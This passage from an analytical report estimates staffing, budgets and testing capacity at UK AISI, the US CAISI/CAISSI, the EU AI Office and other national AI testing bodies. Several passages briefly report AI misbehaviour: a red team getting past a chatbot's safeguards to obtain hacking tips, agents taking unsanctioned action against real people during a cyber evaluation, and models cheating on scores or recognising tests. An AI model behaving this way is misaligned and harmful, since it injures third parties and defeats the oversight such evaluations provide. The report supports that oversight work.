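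Well-known recruits also helped attract others. When Hogarth was first hiring, one candidate doubted that he would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving", who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined a few months later, and Hogarth then used his name to attract other applicants. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving argued that coordination was important and under-resourced, and said that people often asked about his decision because they were considering a similar move.

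The institute's access to unreleased models removes one of the main reasons for evaluators to prefer working at a company. In June 2023 several large developers promised the taskforce early access, and by February 2024 its staff had begun testing models before release. According to The Star, UK AISI was the only government body outside America to get Claude Mythos Preview for testing. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that it also had access to Anthropic's Fable before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

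This advantage is less secure than a salary, because UK AISI has no regulatory power and companies can refuse it access. In the same Lords debate, a speaker said President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make Mythos and Fable unavailable to anyone who wasn't a US citizen. A similar order could leave British testers without the models they were hired to test. It is also unclear how much access the institute has. It describes privileged access to companies' "development approaches", but The Star reports that its researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained.

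A university or small nonprofit would also struggle to match the institute's access to computing power. Its staff have priority access to a national programme worth more than £1.5 billion, which includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol.

Some civil service rules are still an obstacle. Wallich mentioned rigid promotion structures, and argued that name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels can make it harder to spot people with very specialised skills. Security clearance is a particular problem for foreigners. UK AISI can hire people of any nationality, and Xander Davies, who leads a red team there, is American. But the August advert required a clearance that normally calls for five years' residence in Britain. According to Wallich, clearance rules can prevent experts who haven't lived in Britain long from contributing to classified discussions. UK AISI could therefore employ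 evaluators who are of limited use in some emergencies.

### Senior staff and departures

Most of the technical leaders came from AI companies or Oxford, and most of the directors came from government.

| Person | Role | Came from | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investing | In post |
| Oliver Ilott | First director | Prime minister's office | Left in 2025 for a senior post in the parent department |
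| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Returned to GCHQ |
| Henry de Zoete | Director | Government AI adviser and tech founder | In post since August |
| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer | Civil service | In post |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | OpenAI | Part-time vice-chair |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | Google DeepMind, earlier OpenAI | Announced he was leaving to found a nonprofit |
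| Chris Summerfield | Research director | University of Oxford | In post, and still leads a laboratory at Oxford |
| Pawan Mudigonda | Research director | Google DeepMind | In post |

Turnover among the institute's leaders is high for a three-year-old organisation. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported Beaumont's arrival in 2025, and UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported his departure. Leung had split her time between the institute and Downing Street since August 2025. She gave up her full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Irving gave family reasons for moving back to California. In *Reflections on AISI* he called the institute his favourite job so far, so he doesn't seem to have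 left because of pay or frustration with government.

The institute was also changing ministries during this period. UKTN described the science department as scrapped, and Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that the institute would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. In November, the institute's website still listed the old department. The move may bring the institute closer to the people who would need its advice in a crisis, though reorganisations tend to distract staff.

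There seems to be no public figure for turnover among ordinary evaluators. Most of the departures that are easy to find were to nonprofits, universities and other parts of government. Wallich went to the Constellation Institute, a nonprofit that supports AI safety researchers. Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on strategy, became head of the Cooperative AI Foundation. David Krueger, an early adviser, returned to academia after six months. But evaluators who join companies like OpenAI without a public announcement are harder to find, so these cases can't show that few people leave for companies. UK AISI must have hired many more technical staff than it lost, since it tripled in size.

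### Whether the institute enlarged the pool

At the start, UK AISI mostly drew on people who already worked on AI. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce, its first researchers had worked at companies such as DeepMind and Microsoft and at AI safety groups such as Redwood Research. Recruiting from these organisations doesn't increase the total number of AI researchers.

Hiring by UK AISI can create new evaluators, though. In 2023 very few people tested frontier models as their main job, certainly too few to supply the 60 to 80 evaluators UK AISI has now, and METR was adding staff over the same period. The Star describes the institute's employees as coming from intelligence agencies, academia and tech companies, and many of those from agencies and academia had probably never evaluated a frontier model. Davies, who is 25, chose the institute over a tech job in San Francisco after Harvard. The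 lowest pay band starts at £65,000, which suggests that the institute also recruits people early in their careers. More than half of UK AISI's evaluators probably learned the job there.

The institute's hiring hurts other employers mainly at the senior level, because the whole field is short of people like Irving who can supervise beginners. Still, a supervisor who trains several newcomers in government may add more to the core pool than one who does the same research at a company.

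The institute also gives away its software, which increases the number of people elsewhere who can run tests. Wallich said that training he developed with a colleague at the institute had reached more than 400 civil servants. This training gives officials a basic understanding of frontier AI, which should help them use an evaluation but doesn't qualify them to carry one out.

### What about 100 technical staff can do

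The simplest measure of the institute's output is the number of models it has tested. In November 2024, *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung, 2024) reported that it had evaluated 16 models. By December 2025 the total was more than 30, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). The institute had therefore tested at least 15 more in thirteen months, about the same rate as before, although its team had grown. There seems to be no newer total, but the titles and summaries of its 2026 blog posts name seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and two Chinese models with downloadable weights.

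| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 16 in the first year | At least 15 more | No total |
| Blog posts | 23 | 33 | 41 by 26 October |

The institute didn't test more models as its staff grew, because the tests became much larger. Some early tests consisted of hundreds of questions with automatically scored answers. The simulated network attack in the 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview was far more elaborate. The institute also runs experiments that measure how much better people with a model's help do at a potentially harmful task than people without it. Such an experiment can take far more work than a set of questions, but either one counts as testing one model.

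Speed is more relevant to a government in a crisis. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, though it had access before the announcement. In spring 2026, Davies's team got past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The people who did this work already had their tools and computing set up, so a new team of the same size couldn't expect to match their speed.

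Testing is only part of what the staff do. In 2025 they also published the institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released a library for experiments on controlling AI agents, and published a paper in *Science* on how chatbots persuade people, based on research with more than 76,000 participants. Dividing the public output by 100 would give a misleading figure per person, because much of the institute's other work is too sensitive to publish and outsiders contributed to some of the public work. The institute had more than 20 partner organisations by February 2024, and several of them helped it build tests.

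Advice to ministers is even harder to count. In November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote directly to the prime minister (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. A government without its own evaluators would have to get that judgement from a company or a nonprofit.

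The institute now devotes part of its capacity to making its own tests safe. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. Staff then had to investigate what had happened and why, and tighten the security of the testing environment. As models become more capable, a testing body will need more engineers to contain them, even if it tests the same number of models.

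## The US testing centre and the staff it would need

Most of the companies that build frontier models are American, but the US government's testing centre is much smaller than Britain's. In November 2025 the Institute for Law & AI put the US centre's staff at "slightly over 20". There seems to be no later official headcount.

The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By the end of September 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

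### The centre's size in 2026

According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (mid-2026), UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the US centre. If that comparison used the press figure of roughly 100 employees for UK AISI, the US centre had at most about 33. If UK AISI had more staff, say 150, the US centre could have had up to 50, but its budget probably couldn't pay for that many. The US centre seems likely to have between 20 and 30 staff in late 2026.

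These people work in six teams, so a typical team has three to five members. By comparison, METR has sent six people to a single company. Excluding the partnerships team and the centre's managers, perhaps 15 to 25 of the staff belong to the core pool.

The centre doesn't seem to be growing. In March 2026, NIST asked its outside advisers how it could speed up the "recruitment of talented AI researchers" (NIST, 2026). Six months later, CAISI stated on its careers page that none of its six teams was hiring. It gave no reason. The cause could be money, the reorganisation or the wider federal hiring freeze, although the freeze has exemptions for national security jobs.

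### Two figures for the budget

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, UK AISI. Transformer puts it at about $15 million and says UK AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, which fits UK AISI's own figure of £66 million, so the two sources disagree only about the US budget.

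IFP explains the difference. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, and the centre also had a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects. Adding half of the loan to the appropriation gives $15 million for 2026.

The financial year ended on 30 September, so $15 million was the better figure for the spring and summer, but $10 million may be better now. A temporary loan is also a poor basis for hiring permanent staff, which may be one reason the centre isn't advertising jobs.

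### The departures of 2025 and 2026

The centre's survival was in doubt soon after Trump returned to office. In February 2025, after reports that the administration was about to fire up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, Fortune (2025) wrote that the institute seemed to be "effectively done for". In October the Commerce Department laid off about 600 people, including NIST staff, according to a budget office filing cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2025). A department official put the number closer to 440. A judge temporarily blocked the firings. Nobody seems to have published how many of these people, if any, worked on AI testing. The figure of slightly over 20 dates from November, so it probably reflects most of the losses of 2025.

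The centre's best-documented losses in 2026 were among its leaders. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, and that observers attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House acted when it realised he had worked there. According to the official account in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose someone else. The department gave no reason for the change, so its account doesn't contradict the other reports about the motive.

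Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. Sixteen weeks later, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still running the centre as well.

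In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, in which the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

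Three people would be 10% to 15% of the staff, but subtracting them may be wrong, since they could keep directing the centre's tests from their new positions. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money, while critics feared that the White House would alter or suppress its findings.

Directors don't run many tests themselves, so the changes at the top probably did little direct harm to the centre's testing capacity. They may have done more harm to recruitment. About half of the core pool works for AI companies, and what happened to Burns may discourage people at Anthropic who were thinking of joining the government. But the centre still had Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety in mid-2026, and Transformer describes its technical talent as among the strongest in Washington.

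### The National Security Agency's part in testing

The centre is no longer the only federal body with a formal role in testing frontier models. On 2 June 2026, Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which tells the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The order also lets the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, as the Republican senator Budd (2026) pointed out in a letter to the White House.

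According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), if the NSA's director decides after an assessment that a model is a "covered frontier model", the government asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners. The Federation objects that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

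The NSA's staffing isn't public, and the Institute for Law & AI says the secrecy of the agency's work makes it difficult to estimate how much AI talent it has. If the NSA had thirty evaluators, they would more than double the government's total, and nobody outside could tell. But its reputation for hacking isn't good evidence that it has them. One person the institute interviewed said the government's cyber agencies had an acute shortage of people who could manage projects that combine AI and cybersecurity.

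The centre still has a role under the order. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations, including those for biological and chemical weapons, which the NSA's new process doesn't cover. The centre also chairs a taskforce on testing, whose members include the NSA, the departments of defence, energy and homeland security, and the National Institutes of Health. Some tests may therefore use people from several agencies, so adding up the agencies' own figures could count the same work twice.

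### What the centre did when Mythos arrived

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was the kind of surprise that a government testing centre exists to handle. By 21 April the centre was reportedly testing the model and the NSA was using it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), even though the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic had briefed CISA, which protects critical infrastructure, but CISA didn't have access to the model. CISA later got access, and by July one of its teams was using the model to search government software for flaws, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

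So a small team was able to start work quickly, which is encouraging. Its findings and how long the work took aren't public, whereas UK AISI published results within six days of the announcement.

The centre's total output also looks respectable. In May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. That is about two per staff member. The total can't be compared with UK AISI's count of more than 30 models, because one model may go through several evaluations, and the centre's evaluations range from quick automated tests to long investigations. Companies often give the centre versions of their models with fewer safeguards or none, so its staff have less work to do getting around them.

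Its workload was growing at the same time. The May agreements were with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the centre already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Testing five companies' unreleased models, plus the leading Chinese ones, is a lot of work for 20 to 30 people. The centre sometimes shares the work. In July it and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published a preliminary assessment. They found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks, as the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) noted in a letter to the commerce secretary.

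It is much less clear that the people making decisions about Mythos used what the centre knew. Bailey (2026), in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*, says a White House adviser proposed in early May that AI models should have to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". The president's chief of staff backed away from the idea that evening. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a fight among the Commerce Department, national security officials who wanted the intelligence agencies to do the testing, and aides sympathetic to the industry.

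In June the administration used export controls to block Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. According to Transformer, Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, and his office seems to have tested it only days before it went offline. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with influence over the president, including the treasury secretary and several business leaders, and says the centre played only a minor part. Officials could have relied on classified findings that journalists didn't know about. Still, more evaluators at the centre would probably not have changed the outcome, because nobody in government was required to consider their findings.

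Transformer also points out that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6 and on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from the US centre. The lack of credited US findings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the centre shares its results with companies confidentially, according to NIST's March slides, and a company might fix a problem without crediting the centre in public.

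In June the administration ordered the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by Gizmodo, so the centre's published work is now a worse guide to its capacity. The centre has continued to publish some research, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped. NIST's publication list includes later assessments of Chinese models, advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with a task. The missing reports seem to be mainly about tests of American models, which are probably the larger and harder part of the centre's job.

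### The Institute for Progress's estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has made the most detailed public estimate of what the centre needs. It reviewed the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives the centre, talked to people at leading evaluation organisations, and costed two versions. A "limited" centre at $26 million a year would run basic tests for the most serious risks and write baseline standards. An "equipped" centre at $84 million would do all the tasks in the plan, including more frequent tests, work with the intelligence agencies and a leading role in international standards.

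The number of staff can be worked out from the costs. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8, roughly NIST's ratio of internal operating costs to salaries, to get a full cost of about $350,000 per person. It then adds 10% for other overheads, and a further 10% of that total for contracting and grants and 8% for computing.

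If the staff cost P, the whole budget is P × 1.10 × 1.18, or about 1.3P, so each employee adds about $454,000. Dividing each centre's budget by that amount gives 57 people for the limited centre and 185 for the equipped one.

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, plus half of the loan | 33 |
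| $20 million | Ceiling in a House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's limited centre | 57 |
| $27 million | President's request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's equipped centre | 185 |
| $100 million | Draft Great American AI Act | 220 |

The result for $10 million is very close to the centre's staff of slightly over 20 in November 2025, so the cost per person seems about right.

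IFP also gives the cost of each of the equipped centre's four main areas of work, which allows a second check on the 185.

| Area of work | Cost | People at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
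| Total | $52.0 million | 149 |

IFP assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, which adds 15 to 25 people and brings the total to between 164 and 174. With overheads, contracting and computing, they would cost $74 million to $79 million. The remaining $5 million to $10 million may pay for leadership or more support staff, and IFP describes the $84 million as a maximum. A range of 165 to 185 people is therefore a safer estimate than exactly 185.

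IFP's typical salary is at the top of the $120,579 to $195,200 range that CAISI offered when it advertised for a research scientist in December 2025. At the middle of that range, $84 million would pay for nearly 230 people. But even $195,200 is about $90,000 below the lowest salary in METR's recent adverts, and IFP expects senior researchers to need more than the normal federal maximum, which NIST has special authority to pay. Hiring fewer people at higher salaries is probably more realistic.

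IFP's assumption that a test can run for many years before it needs a major update is more doubtful. IFP uses it to argue that the centre could hire most of its engineers early and later move them from building tests to running them. No model had completed UK AISI's 32-step network attack before April 2026, but by May a newer version of Mythos was completing it in most attempts. Evaluators learn little about how new models differ from a test that they all pass, so someone has to build a harder one. Building harder tests would probably keep the 70 people in the largest area of work busy permanently.

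### Where the staff would come from

About 109 of the equipped centre's staff would work in the two areas that include evaluations. Some of them would write standards or study the use of AI abroad, so perhaps 80 to 100 would be evaluators. The centre would need 55 to 85 more evaluators than it has now.

The earlier estimates for the AI companies, the independent groups, UK AISI and the US centre add up to a core pool of very roughly 220 to 345 people, not counting academics. About 145 to 240 of them work at the companies and independent groups, which are the most likely sources of experienced recruits. An equipped centre that hired only experienced evaluators would have to take between a quarter and three-fifths of that group, while paying less than nearly all of their current employers. It could also hire only US citizens. Hiring that many people in a year would be impossible, and it would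 be undesirable anyway because it would leave the independent groups with few staff.

The limited centre would be much smaller, with 57 staff. If the same share of them were evaluators, it would need at most about 15 more evaluators. It could probably find them if it had a permanent director and recruited with determination.

To become an equipped centre, the US centre would have to train most of its evaluators itself, as UK AISI seems to have done. UK AISI's technical staff grew by about 60% a year. At that rate, the US centre would take about two years to grow from 22 people to 57, and four and a half years to reach 185. It could well be slower, because UK AISI grew with strong backing from the prime minister's office and exemptions from normal civil service pay.

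Congress hasn't provided the money either. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the centre a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. According to Transformer, lawmakers tried to add about that much to the AI Security and Innovation Act, but a House rule limited them to $20 million. The president's 2027 request of $27 million would pay for the limited centre, but it predates Mythos. IFP suggests that the Commerce Department could move money from elsewhere in NIST, whose main research account is about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of it flexible.

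### How much of the work AI can do

All of these numbers are based on the assumption that an evaluator will get through about as much work in a few years as one does today. That is doubtful, because AI tools already do some of the work.

The US centre automates parts of its evaluation work. NIST's March slides describe automated tests of programming, mathematics and general reasoning. To study how attackers could hijack an AI agent, the centre built an imitation of Google's office software and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files, which would have taken people a very long time. It also has an automated red-teaming system that generates attacks on a model, keeps those that work best, and develops them further. The system measures how much effort an attacker needs to break into each model, which is more informative than testing with a fixed list of attacks because a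 fixed list often makes a model look more secure than it is.

Reading transcripts is another obvious task to automate. The US centre and UK AISI already use AI to search them for suspicious passages, so people don't have to read everything.

Designing a test is harder to automate. When METR asked models to invent new AI evaluations, its researchers found none of the results useful. Elicitation is probably in between. AI could presumably try many set-ups overnight, but a person would still have to judge whether a low score reflects the model's limits or a poor set-up.

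People also have to check automated scores, because an agent can get a high score by cheating. A government has another reason for caution, since the best tools for checking a company's model may come from that company or a rival.

How much staff time the tools save depends mainly on the share of the work that they can't do. Suppose evaluators spend half their time choosing which risks to test, designing tests and interpreting results, and the other half writing routine code, running tests and reading transcripts. If AI doubles the speed of the second half, 75 people can do the work of 100. Even if AI did the second half instantly, the work would still need 50 people. The even split is a guess, and the share that requires people will shrink as the models improve.

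But the amount of testing is growing too. UK AISI's team became much larger between 2024 and 2025 without testing models any faster, because each test involved more work. Better models need harder tasks, longer runs and more secure test environments. They are also better at cheating and at recognising tests, which makes their transcripts harder to interpret. For the next year or two, these demands seem likely to take up much of the time the tools save, so IFP's estimate is still a reasonable guide to how many people are needed, though it could be far too high after that.

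Its computing budget looks less safe. The 8% for computing comes to about $5.7 million a year for the equipped centre and $1.8 million for the limited one. If ten long attempts at one task cost $5,000, as in the earlier example for university groups, the limited centre could afford about 350 such sets a year. That would be enough to test ten models on 35 tasks each, with nothing left for the AI tools that would build the tests and read the transcripts. Companies may give the centre free tokens for their own models, as they do for METR, but a centre that used more AI to save on staff would have to spend some of the savings on computing.

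## The European AI Office and other national institutes

The European Union has the legal power over AI companies that UK AISI lacks, but fewer people who can test a model. Since 2 August 2026, the European AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), has been able to demand access to frontier models and evaluate them. Companies that refuse risk fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and the pool of independent evaluators it could turn to as "thinner still".

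### How many people work there

Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that in late July 2026 the Office had 145 staff in six teams, and that 38 of them worked on AI safety. Two days earlier, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit with the new powers had 36 staff. Vacancies could easily explain the difference.

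The Office took about two years longer than planned to reach this size. In May 2024, the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* reported that it would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June. A year after its launch it had just over 100, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the figure at more than 125 in 2025 and said the Office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160.

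There is only a rough figure for staff with technical training. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a Polish member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, replied that the Office's safety unit had over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). This suggests the unit has at least 20 or so technical staff. The Commission also recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the Office in 2024, but some may work in other units or have left.

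### Enforcers and testers

Most of the 145 staff don't test models. The European Commission lists lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants among them, and some of the six units promote the use of AI. Regulation and Compliance, the unit most involved in enforcement apart from the safety unit, has 34 people.

The AI Office has begun enforcement by asking AI companies for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A lawyer can draft such a request, but somebody has to judge whether the tests a company describes in its answer were any good. People who spend much of the year judging such tests belong in the core pool, even if they never run any themselves.

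Perhaps 15 to 25 of the 38 safety staff are in the core pool. This is a guess, based on how many have technical backgrounds and on the fact that some of those probably spend most of their time managing contracts or writing guidance. McAleese classified the whole Office as governance, so his technical total excludes these staff.

The Office is likely to grow, though it isn't clear by how much. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to hire 53 more people. By July 2026 the Commission was proposing 38 new posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If all 38 went to the two units above, those units would have 110 people. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

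### Sixty experts chosen in advance

The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, which the EU's AI Act requires it to have. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), applications opened on 16 June 2025 and closed in September, and the Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026. The panel is an example of a public body choosing its outside experts before it needs them. The process took nearly a year, so a government that began the same process only when a crisis started would get its experts too late to help with it.

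In its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), the European Commission asked applicants for a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of scientific impact, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. These areas include evaluating models and measuring the computing power used in training, so an expert could join without ever having tested a model. The criteria also favour people who publish, so Gareth, the hypothetical evaluator in London, might find it hard to prove his scientific impact after three years of confidential tests.

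Most of the panel's 60 members work in academia, according to the European Commission's list. Perhaps 10 to 20 of the 60 belong to the core pool, and a count of evaluators by employer will already include some of them. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, is on the panel and runs Apollo Research.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at 60 members. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, which leaves at most 12 places for everyone else on a full panel. Each of these countries should have between one and three members if suitable people apply.

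The Commission filled 11 of the 12 places, including two each for Americans, Britons and Canadians. All 27 EU countries have a member, and seven, including France, Germany and Poland, have the maximum of three. This limit presumably kept out some well-qualified people from the larger countries, but it probably did less harm than a rule like the US centre's, which excludes all foreigners.

Nationality is also a poor indicator of where the experts work. Three members from EU countries, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, are at a research centre in Cambridge, England, according to the University of Cambridge. The three members at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany are Egyptian, Ukrainian and Chinese.

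Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This excludes all the evaluators at AI companies, who make up about half of the core pool. Applicants had to declare jobs, consultancy and research funding from the past five years, along with current investments and relevant interests of close family members. The Commission publishes the declarations. Past employment doesn't disqualify anyone, so people who learned to test models at a company can join after they leave.

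**Tasks.** The panel advises the Office on how to evaluate models and on which ones are powerful enough to need stricter rules. If a majority of members agree, it can also issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a risk across the EU. The alert allows the Commission to use its powers to investigate. A member who leads a task can ask the Commission to demand information from a company if a third of the panel (20 people) supports the request.

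Testing would be the most important task in an emergency. The Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. These members have already signed confidentiality declarations, and the Commission has checked their expertise and interests, which should save weeks.

But the experts keep their ordinary jobs, and neither the call nor the regulation commits them to a fixed number of days. The Commission must consult members before giving them a task, and it pays them only for tasks the Office has requested. An advisory task normally involves up to three people. The Office can therefore ask 60 people for help, but it is impossible to say how many would be free in a given week.

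There is also a reserve list of applicants who met the criteria but didn't get a place. Its stated purpose is to replace members who leave. In a crisis it could be more valuable as a second list of people to call, although they haven't had to commit any time either.

The panel has had little chance to show how fast it can work. It first met in the summer, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). On 9 October it held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models. The meeting came about eleven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but later incidents may have prompted it, and members could have advised the Office informally before then.

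### The testing that the Office buys

In May 2025 the European Commission invited bids for testing and related work worth €9 million, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice divides the work into six lots. Five cover different risks, and the sixth covers software and cloud support for testing AI agents.

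| Lot | Subject | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | FAR.AI (leader), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp |
| 2 | Cyber offence | — |
| 3 | Loss of control | — |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| 5 | Risks to society | Technopolis Group, TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, academics from Leiden and Oxford |
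| 6 | Software for testing agents | — |

The names come from *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) and Technopolis Group. A dash marks missing information and doesn't mean the Commission failed to find a contractor.

Contractors for the five risks help the Office work out how a model could cause harm, then build tests that only the Commission can see, so companies can't tune their models to pass them. The Office can also order larger pieces of work, such as red-teaming or experiments on how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. This may be the most useful part in an emergency, since the contract is already in place.

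The contracts pay for few people, though. FAR.AI's contract lasts three years, and Technopolis Group's runs to the end of 2028. Spread over three years, €9 million is €3 million a year. If a contractor's employee costs €250,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for 12 people across all six lots, or an average of two per lot, with nothing left for computing. Six organisations share the first lot, so most of them probably work on it only part-time.

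The contracts also add few evaluators to the world's total, because FAR.AI, SecureBio and EquiStamp were already testing models. SecureBio had an earlier contract with the US centre for the same kind of work (SecureBio, 2026). Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, is also a member of the scientific panel. The panel's independence rules cover ties to AI providers, so they don't stop the Office's contractors from joining. But the Commission must consider conflicts of interest when it assigns a task, and it would be sensible not to ask Gleave to review FAR.AI's tests.

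The European Commission seems to recognise that it depends heavily on foreign expertise. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and that the EU urgently needs some of this expertise within its borders. The plan promises support for a new European evaluation capacity in 2027, which must cover cybersecurity, but gives no staff numbers. If the new body recruits experienced evaluators, it will compete with the AI Office and its contractors for many of the same people.

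### Institutes in other countries

The figures for other countries are much less certain. Most of the table's information dates from 2024 or 2025, and one entry is a plan and another a budget instead of a count. A dash again means only that the table has no figure.

| Country | Body | Staff | Has it tested a frontier model itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | About 30 in late 2025, with a target of about 200 | Unclear, but took part in joint tests in 2025 |
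| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, 2024, part of a state research institute | About 30 planned for 2025 | Unclear, but took part in joint tests in 2025 |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, 2024, at Nanyang Technological University | — | Yes, jointly with the UK and the US in 2024 |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, 2024 | —, but C$50 million over five years from 2024 | Unclear, but took part in joint tests in 2025 |
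| France | INESIA, 2025, a partnership of existing public bodies | — | Unclear, but took part in joint tests in 2025 |
| India | AI Safety Institute, 2025, a hub for universities and other institutes | — | Unclear |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association, 2025, a network of laboratories and universities | — | Yes, through members such as Shanghai AI Laboratory |

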